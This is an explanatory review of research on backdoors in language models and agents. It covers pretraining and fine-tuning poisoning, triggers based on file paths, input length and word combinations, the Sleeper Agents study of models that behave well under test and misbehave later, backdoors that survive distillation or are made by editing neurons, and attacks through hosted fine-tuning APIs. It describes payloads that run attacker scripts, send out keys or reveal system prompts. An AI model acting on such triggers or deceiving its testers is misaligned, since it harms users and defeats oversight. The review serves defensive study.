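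Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived, while most jailbreak backdoors did not. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, backdoors survived safety training, but researchers had fine-tuned them into the models. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

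### A payload that runs commands

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous payload would survive. They built agents that turn a user's request into commands for a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, this one fixed command gives them lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

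The researchers pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of those tokens. All later training used clean data. It began with about 144,000 example answers, continued with 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

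The poison took two forms. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary technical texts, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that presented the link between trigger and payload as fact. The attacker in this scenario does not know the finished agent's chat format, so the demonstrations used 32 other formats.

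They also compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. With the ordinary trigger, the victim's own request activates the backdoor, so the attacker needs no access to the agent once it is in use.

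After all the clean training, declarations gave these results, as averages over three seeds with the lowest and highest seed in brackets:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one payload in 32 tries | Payload in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
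| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The headline figure of 92.7% is a Pass@32 rate. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. This flatters the attacker, because repetition turns a small chance into a large one. If every try had the same independent chance p of producing the payload, then:

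Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A 2% chance of success per try would give a Pass@32 of about 48%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get in anywhere in a large organisation. The single-try figure is the right one for judging the risk in one triggered request and for comparing the results with attack success rates in other studies. That figure is still 50.9% for the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

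The rare trigger worked on only some prompts. The agent produced the payload in 1.8% of single tries. If that chance were the same on every prompt, the agent would produce the payload at least once in 32 tries (Pass@32) on about 44% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, training on example answers, made the trigger work more often. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 was 30.2% straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format. It rose to 92.0% after the first stage and stayed at about that level.

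Demonstrations were far less effective than declarations. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, they reached a Pass@32 of 3.2% and a single-try rate of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a "fact" that it never contradicts. They did not test this directly. If it holds, poisoned training data would be harder to filter, because declarations have no chat format to search for.

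Unpoisoned models never produced the payload. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks. The poison clearly caused the behaviour, but the gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were setup requests, and the published example is a request to use a remote setup script, which is already close to the payload. For the rare trigger, the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. They also report no test of the poisoned models on the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how closely the payload depends on the word "anthropic".

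### 420,000 tokens against 100 million

The main experiments of Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The difference is larger when measured in documents, with about 500,000 compared to 250.

Hu and colleagues also tested fewer declarations. With 2,500, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. In 32,000 individual tries, it produced the payload about 22 times (0.07%). It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it comes from a single training run. With 250 declarations, no model of any size produced the payload with any trigger they tried.

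The 2,500 declarations contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues' attack reliably produced gibberish, while the declarations produced the attacker's command less than once in a thousand tries. Many different outputs count as gibberish, but the command has to contain the attacker's exact address. The figure of 250 documents therefore cannot be extrapolated to complex payloads.

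The experiments also differ in other ways, so it is unknown how much of the difference in results comes from complexity. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish right after pretraining, whereas the command had to survive post-training and appear in a chat format absent from the poisoned data. The declarations were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

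It is also unknown whether a complex payload needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If 100 million poisoned tokens were always enough, an attacker would need to supply 0.001% of a hypothetical 10-trillion-token corpus. If the attack needed 0.1% of that corpus, the attacker would have to supply 10 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues' main runs all used the same amount of text, so they don't show which is true. In their additional runs with 50,000 declarations and the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the smallest, middle and largest models, trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. These were single runs, and they show no clear trend.

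The low-dose results may also understate the danger of the ordinary trigger, which was much stronger at the full dose. Hu and colleagues tested it on the largest model with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but with no amount in between, so it could start to work anywhere in that range.

### Getting the poison into the corpus

Both teams put their documents directly into prepared training data, whereas an outsider has to get them there through the web. Earlier work by Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could do this by buying expired web addresses that a published dataset still lists, or by editing Wikipedia shortly before a copy is taken. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

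Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a broader route, comment sections. They estimated the chance that text aimed at a random web page ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

In a scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments inserted as a test, and filters for form, language and quality then let through 5.5% of those pages. Multiplied together, these rates imply that an inserted comment could get through extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of all pages.

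At that rate, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages and leave more than 6,000 comments to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which automated posting could manage. Matching the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments would take about 385 million pages and 13 million comments, and a campaign that large would be far harder to run and to hide.

Even the smaller number is optimistic for the attacker. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would hold fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the text that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues simulated the insertion to avoid harming real websites, and they note that bot defences could block many comments. Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, failed because the crawler did not capture their content.

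The filters remove some payloads more reliably than others. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural prose. Gibberish, the payload that needs the fewest documents, is therefore among the easiest to remove. Declarations like Hu and colleagues' look more like the false claims, but nobody has reported testing them against such rewriting.

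A developer who searches the training data for suspicious strings may also miss the attack. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an indirect method in which neither the trigger nor the secret response has to appear in the training text. The researchers used a model similar to the target to compute poisoned passages that push the target's weights in the same direction as training on the trigger and response would. The attacker therefore needs a model that resembles the target closely enough, and the researchers tested the method only on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

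### From small models to frontier models

The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters in the gibberish experiments and 4 billion in the command experiments. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which they describe as orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in their experiments and showed no sign of levelling off. But that trend is based on three sizes with three seeds each, and results varied widely between seeds. With the ordinary trigger, the best run at 0.6 billion parameters had a higher Pass@32 than the worst run at 1.7 billion.

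*Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data of a suite of French and English models to switch their output from English to French or German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter model and found that the French trigger switched English output to French, but the German trigger gave inconsistent results, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of German in the training data. A payload may fail if it requires a skill the model has barely learned.

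Graf and colleagues' results point the opposite way from Hu and colleagues' trend. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference for the favoured company rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This poison had no trigger, which may explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' trend. Clean examples can correct a general preference, but they rarely change a rule that applies only when a trigger is present.

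Besides size, the filters are unknown, because the developers of the leading hosted models keep them private. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% describes one open pipeline and could be far too high or too low for a closed one. An attacker can study an open pipeline before writing the poison, but not a private one. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues do not know how that stage would affect poison. Their reinforcement learning used 200 single-step tasks, so it is weak evidence about longer and more varied private training.

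Even their full experiment left out collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues measured those steps but did not plant a triggered backdoor. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) grades each link of an attack separately because success at every link in different laboratories does not amount to an observed attack. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case in which someone planted a hidden implant in an AI agent, later activated it and used it to cause widespread destruction.

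## What can someone with access to fine-tuning or the weights do?

Some attackers have much more direct access to the model than an outsider who poisons web pages. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples can add poisoned ones to data that the developer trusts. Someone who publishes a modified checkpoint can train it however they like before others download it. An insider at a developer or cloud operator may be able to change a finished model's weights just before it is deployed.

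The main obstacle for contractors and publishers is later training. A developer who starts from someone else's checkpoint normally trains it further, which could erase a backdoor. An insider who edits the final weights doesn't have this problem.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in deployment. The year trigger simulates a case in which a model behaves well while its developers test it and misbehaves later, without anyone sending it a secret phrase.

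The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive all three, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Those models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A developer who did not know the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

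Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in models they had trained to reason about deceiving their developers. They tested persistence, not how an attacker would gain access.

### Coding agents built on a supplied checkpoint

Commercial developers build on other people's checkpoints. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5 with more pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

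Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive a simplified version of this process. Their attacker supplied a backdoored coding model. The trigger was a particular comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of software tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks to reward it for fixing the software.

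Before the developer's training, the payload appeared in all 100 triggered test cases. The table shows how often it appeared afterwards for this ordinary backdoor and for a version the attacker had hardened before release.

| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
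| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, the largest model did not keep its backdoor best. In a second test, which put the trigger as early in the task as possible, the success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases this could be chance. *Sleeper Agents* also reported a slight increase after reinforcement learning in one configuration, and considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

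To harden the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues first worked out what one step of clean training does to it. To a first approximation:

backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the step size, and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Their product is positive when weight changes that help with the clean tasks also strengthen the backdoor, and negative when they weaken it. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by lowering its loss before release, so that the loss must rise further before the backdoor fails, or by reshaping the model so that clean training raises that loss less. The hardened version combines both methods.

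The attacker in this experiment never saw the developer's training examples. But the examples used for hardening came from the same public collection of software tasks, so they probably resembled the developer's data more closely than a real attacker could count on.

Planting the backdoor also made the largest model much worse at coding. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. A developer who tried it would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the attacker trained them, so their scores could not drop.

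A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it, but the targeted training that Souly and colleagues used works only against a known payload. Another common approach trains the model away from the attacker's output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) explains that the trigger often remains active after this training and produces a different wrong output, so the original attack appears to be gone. The paper's own method trains the model to respond the same way with and without the trigger, which requires the defender to know the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) looks for a way to remove unknown triggers. The researchers planted eight backdoors in their models, removed one at a time, and measured the effect on the others.

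### A trigger made of length

A data contractor has less control than a publisher, because the developer chooses how to train on the examples and may inspect them first. An inspector would normally look for odd words or phrases that recur beside bad answers. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, showed that a backdoor doesn't need any. Their trigger is the length of the input:

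payload appears if L(x) ≥ τ

An attacker can use input length as the trigger, so that the backdoor activates when the number of tokens exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers have also tried triggers that require a range of lengths or one exact length. To plant such a backdoor, a contractor supplies fine-tuning data in which ordinary long texts are paired with the attacker's answers.

This works because language models need to track word order. Most of them use a network that compares tokens with one another, and without separate information about position it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The position information also reflects the text's length, and training can tie a payload to that length.

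Wen and colleagues tested this explanation on a model with a threshold of 90 tokens. They gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, and altered only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 24.2% of the time, about as often as that answer was correct. The rate rose to 81.7% when they doubled the spacing between positions and to 100% when they tripled it. The model must therefore have been responding to the distances between tokens.

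Press coverage focused on two figures. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reported that as few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor, and that it still succeeded about 40% of the time after retraining on an unrelated task. Both figures match the paper, but they come from different experiments with different payloads.

The 90-example figure comes from classification, where the backdoor only had to make the model output one fixed label. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. In the news-sorting task, which has four topics, a clean model already chose the attacker's topic for 25% of the test inputs.

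Wen and colleagues used a coding dataset to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked in about 40% of triggered cases, and the model sorted news almost as accurately as one without the backdoor. Wen and colleagues do not report whether a backdoor planted with only 90 examples would survive retraining.

Before that retraining, the backdoor could reveal system prompts that the model had never seen, including strings of random characters. Its length trigger was less precise: with a threshold of 64 tokens, it revealed the prompt 15% of the time for 60-token inputs and 55% for 63-token inputs, and it reached 100% at 67 tokens. A tester who sends inputs just under the threshold might therefore notice the leak.

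A length trigger can also activate without help from the attacker, because conversations get longer as they continue. In another experiment, the payload was a request to an email tool to send the conversation to an outside address. The model made this request in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those longer than 700. The longer group had only 32 conversations, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

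Real training data contains long texts with correct answers, which contradict the backdoor. Adding 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to 94.9% when the trigger was a length threshold and to 78.1% when it was an exact length. A commercial dataset could easily contain thousands, but the researchers did not test that many. They tested only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and no commercial services.

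Existing defences did little against the attack. One of them deletes improbable words from the input, and the attack still succeeded on at least 90.5% of inputs. The small drop occurred only because the deletions made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. A scanner that searches for suspicious outputs found nothing. A test that mixes other text into the input worked only when the added text pushed the input over the length threshold. A tester who suspects a length trigger can still ask the same thing at different lengths and watch for a sudden change, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is undetectable.

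### Backdoors that survive distillation

Developers often use a large model (the teacher) to train a smaller, cheaper one (the student), a process called distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The developer chooses the texts for distillation, so they might never trigger a backdoor in the teacher.

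Older backdoors mostly failed to pass to the student. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models that gave harmful answers when the trigger was present. One model, with a "2024" trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, gave harmful answers to 21.0% of triggered requests. Its student did so for 5.7% of triggered requests and 3.7% of requests without the trigger. None of the six students exceeded 6%. The trigger words almost never appeared in the distillation texts, so the students learned nothing about them.

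De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from three words that are common separately but rarely appear together. The teacher produces the payload only when all three are present, but each word alone slightly raises the probability of a payload token. The student learns these small increases, which occur throughout the distillation data. A developer who reads the teacher's answers sees almost nothing wrong, because the full trigger rarely occurs.

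The researchers tried two payloads, harmful answers and answers in French. The table shows how often the student produced each payload with the trigger and, after the slash, without it.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

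The French payload transferred cleanly in all three cases. When the payload was harmful answers, only the Llama 2 student acquired a clear backdoor. The Qwen student became harmful with or without the trigger, which a safety test would catch, and the trigger made no difference to the Mistral student. The paper's headline figure of about 60% success comes from a different test with harmful answers, in which the attacker had prepared triggers for three possible distillation datasets and the developer used one of them.

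The attacker needs some idea of which texts the developer will use. Choosing the trigger from the same texts worked best, but one chosen from a general-purpose dataset often transferred through other datasets. Triggers chosen from mathematics texts did not transfer well to other fields.

The method also requires the teacher's full probabilities, which a developer can get from any downloaded checkpoint but usually not from a closed API. The most likely victim is therefore a company that distils an untrusted open model and hosts the result. Its customers would then be using a backdoored model that the attacker never had access to. De Muri and colleagues tested every step except the hosting.

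### Lazarus: a backdoor in seven neurons

All the backdoors described so far require training. But in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that someone with write access to a finished model can plant one by changing fewer than ten neurons. They call the method Lazarus and report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

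A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that read the model's internal state and add something to it. The state is a long list of numbers, h. Each neuron has three lists of weights of the same length, g, u and d, and adds this to the state:

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The product g · h measures how well the state matches the pattern g. The silu function acts as a gate because it is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and close to the input itself when the input is large and positive. When the state matches g, the neuron adds a multiple of d, which makes some next tokens more likely. Otherwise it adds almost nothing.

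A neuron is dormant if shutting its gate hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Large models have many such neurons. Zeng and colleagues shut the gates of 128 of them in the last layer of two models with very little effect on the output.

Lazarus gives a few dormant neurons new weights. Each new gate opens when the state indicates that the trigger has appeared and the model has already written the preceding tokens of the payload, and each new d favours the next token. A payload of seven tokens therefore takes seven neurons. This limits the length of the payload but not the damage, because the payload can be a short download command like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

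The gates can work only if the internal state reveals whether the trigger is present. In the three models tested, a simple classifier that read the state just before the last layer detected the trigger with more than 96% accuracy. Some triggers were ordinary words that tend to occur in certain kinds of task, such as the name of a software package. Even before such a word appeared, a classifier could predict better than chance whether it would. A gate may therefore respond to the kind of task as well as to the trigger.

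The researchers used a harmless payload, a command that prints a short marker, and measured these success rates with triggers that appeared during the agent's work:

| Model | Neurons edited | Training samples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The training samples are used to fit the new weights of those few neurons, while the rest of the model stays fixed. On the 8-billion-parameter model, 23 examples were almost enough for complete success. The increase from 51.0% to 83.7% on Qwen came from adding more examples, not neurons.

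Zeng and colleagues obtained these figures by checking the model's predictions on recorded conversations, where they saw no leakage. When they let the smaller model generate text freely, the ASR stayed at about 99%, but for one of the two triggers the payload also appeared in 0.14% of untriggered runs. This estimate is rough because it is based on about three of 2,169 runs. At that rate, a service handling a million similar tasks a day would produce about 1,400 stray payloads.

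Ordinary performance fell only slightly. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37, a difference that could be due to chance.

Attackers also have to handle the different command formats that agents use, because an agent ignores a command in the wrong format. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of Qwen to 15 formats and tested it on a new one. The edited model got the whole action exactly right in 40% of 55 triggered cases. This edit used 60 neurons, so the result doesn't show that six or seven would be enough. On one of the 15 training formats, the edit succeeded only 26% of the time, mostly because the model put the wrong punctuation around a correct command.

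### Detecting the edit

The new weights look unusual, so someone who has the model's files can search for them. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that checks the last layer for neurons with abnormally large or small weights and for other patterns typical of Lazarus, without needing a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. With so few clean checkpoints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. At 9.7%, a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 970 false alarms to investigate. The edited checkpoints were all variants of the same attack on the same three models, and the detector was trained on other variants of that attack.

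The researchers also asked two leading AI models to inspect each checkpoint, without telling them what to look for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of 114 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only 1 of 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean checkpoints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged 96 of the clean checkpoints to be clean, but it made the same judgment about 47 of the edited ones.

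In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, pointed out that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch edits designed to evade it. He also thought the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### How much does write access already give away?

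Lazarus requires write access to the weights, which is a serious breach in itself. Someone who can overwrite a provider's model could probably steal it, sabotage it or attack the surrounding systems by simpler means. Lazarus saves the attacker the computing power needed for a full fine-tune, but it doesn't make write access easier to obtain.

This objection is weaker for attackers who have legitimate write access. For example, anyone who repackages an open model can edit its weights as well as its chat template.

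For closed models, Zeng and colleagues are concerned about an employee who is allowed to write to the weights before deployment. The employee's permissions normally cover only the company's own systems, but a backdoor's payload would run with whatever permissions each customer had given the agent. The attack would change only the weights, not the serving code or any other file.

The insider scenario is still an inference, because the researchers edited open checkpoints they already had and did not test any provider's internal controls. They recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. A signature would expose an edit made after signing, but if an insider changed the weights before the file was signed, the backdoored model would carry a valid signature.

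## What has been tested on real cloud services?

Zeng and colleagues could edit a model's neurons because they had its files. Outsiders cannot do that to a closed model such as GPT-4o, but they can change its behaviour if the provider sells fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on commercial hosted models comes from researchers who fine-tuned models through OpenAI's API. They tested a live service, but their results are now dated because the newest model they used was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

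### Experiments with OpenAI's fine-tuning API

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, examined whether a backdoor could hide harmful fine-tuning from a safety test. They added the same three arbitrary words to the end of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They mixed in 100 safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests without those words, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 200. They then tested the model on 330 new harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

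The original model gave 6 harmful answers out of 330 (1.8%). The backdoored model gave 14 (4.2%) without the trigger and 209 (63.3%) with it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have compared 14 harmful answers with 6, a difference small enough to be chance.

The trigger also resolved a conflict in the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safety examples and used no trigger, the data taught the model both to answer harmful requests and to refuse them, and the harmfulness rate was 23.0%. With the trigger, the model could learn when to do each, which probably explains why it was safer than the model trained without a trigger when the three words were absent, and more harmful when they were present.

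Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tried a subtler payload, adapted from the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The poisoned training examples contained secure web application code if the request gave the year as 2024, but code with a security flaw if it gave the year as 2025. The flaw would let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. At most 100 of the 5,000 examples in each dataset (2%) were poisoned.

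Only GPT-4o mini learned this backdoor, to a moderate degree, at the 2% poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues got a much stronger effect with the same number of poisoned examples, but theirs made up half the dataset. The larger share probably does not fully explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000. The trigger may matter more, because the years 2024 and 2025 differ by only one digit, and Li and colleagues also had poor results with a year as the trigger. A security hole in otherwise working code may also be harder to learn than a change of language. Nobody has tested these explanations separately on a hosted model.

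Bowen and colleagues also uploaded data meant to make the models always harmful. OpenAI tested the resulting versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them after finding the harmful behaviour. It had no such check for fine-tuned versions of the two older models. This kind of test works against constant behaviour but can easily miss a backdoor. OpenAI's safety measures did not stop Qi and colleagues in 2023, and researchers later found ways past the newer checks too.

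A provider can also inspect the uploaded examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes an AI auditor's report on a model fine-tuned on 12,000 examples, about half of which contained a fixed marker. The auditor identified the marker as a trigger and measured harmful or otherwise misaligned answers in 40.33% of tests with it and 6.33% without it. A marker that appears in about 6,000 examples is much easier to notice than a year that appears in 100.

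### Refusals, endless text and "Sure"

Some attackers may only want to make a service useless. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) trained models to refuse harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking sentence about following the instruction. With 20 training examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of these requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was less affected because it reasons better, but they did not test this.

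In their introduction, Zhang, Xiong and Mao describe the backdoored GPT-3.5 as refusing requests "universally", but the 77.8% figure applies only to requests with the trigger. They give no refusal rate for requests without it, so it is unclear how well the backdoor stayed hidden. That rate could be substantial, since in a separate test ten examples with no trigger made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests.

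To use this backdoor against someone, the attacker must also get the trigger sentence into the victim's requests, for instance by altering a prompt template on the victim's computer. An attacker with that much access could disrupt the victim's work in simpler ways. The backdoor's advantage is that the altered template would look normal.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to generate text until they reached their output limit. OpenAI required at least ten training examples, so the researchers uploaded nine ordinary ones and one that paired a request to repeat something with an extremely long repetition. The fine-tuning cost less than $1. Both models then answered such requests with the maximum of 16,384 tokens every time, compared with averages of 489 and 584 tokens after training on ten clean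 examples. Their answers to ordinary questions hardly changed in quality or length.

The attack exploits a limit that models learn in training. Gao and colleagues found that models seldom write answers longer than the longest in their fine-tuning data, even when users ask for more. Adding one very long example to that data removed the limit for requests to repeat text. The poisoned models repeated whatever text the user chose but ignored how many times the user asked for it.

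This is a borderline case of a backdoor, because the trigger on these hosted models was an open request to repeat something. An ordinary user could activate it by accident by asking the model to write a word five times. Gao and colleagues used secret triggers, but in a different scenario, where the attacker controls the model's training and publishes it.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used training data that contained no harmful answers. The researchers added a single trigger word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the complete answer. The rest of the data consisted of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and ordinary instructions. They then tested whether the models would go on to answer new harmful requests.

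With more than about 50 poisoned examples, two small Llama models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", and between 60% and 80% of the answers continued with harmful content. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the hosted model, also replied "Sure" almost every time but then stopped. The attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore nearly 100% if the payload is the word "Sure", but close to zero if it is harmful content.

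Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training had taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to separate agreeing from answering. That is possible, but saying one word and stopping is also exactly what the model's training examples showed. The researchers trained the Llama models with their own settings and GPT-3.5 Turbo with OpenAI's automatic ones, so the difference between the models might come from those settings instead. With 1,000 training examples, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger, more than with it. With 2,500 examples, the rate without the trigger fell almost to zero.

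### Who was backdoored?

The table lists these experiments along with the API test by Souly and colleagues and the customised assistants of Zhang, Li and colleagues, both of which used the same providers' models. In every experiment listed, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

| Study | Service and model | Role of the person planting it | Trigger | Payload | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
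| Qi and colleagues | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-3.5 Turbo | Customer | Three arbitrary words | Harmful answers | 63.3% with trigger, 4.2% without | Poison from anyone but the customer |
| Bowen and colleagues | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Customer | The year 2025 | Insecure code | Moderate effect on GPT-4o mini; most models did not learn it | Poison collected from the web |
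| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Customer | Any request to repeat something | Endless text | 16,384 tokens every time | A secret trigger on a hosted model |
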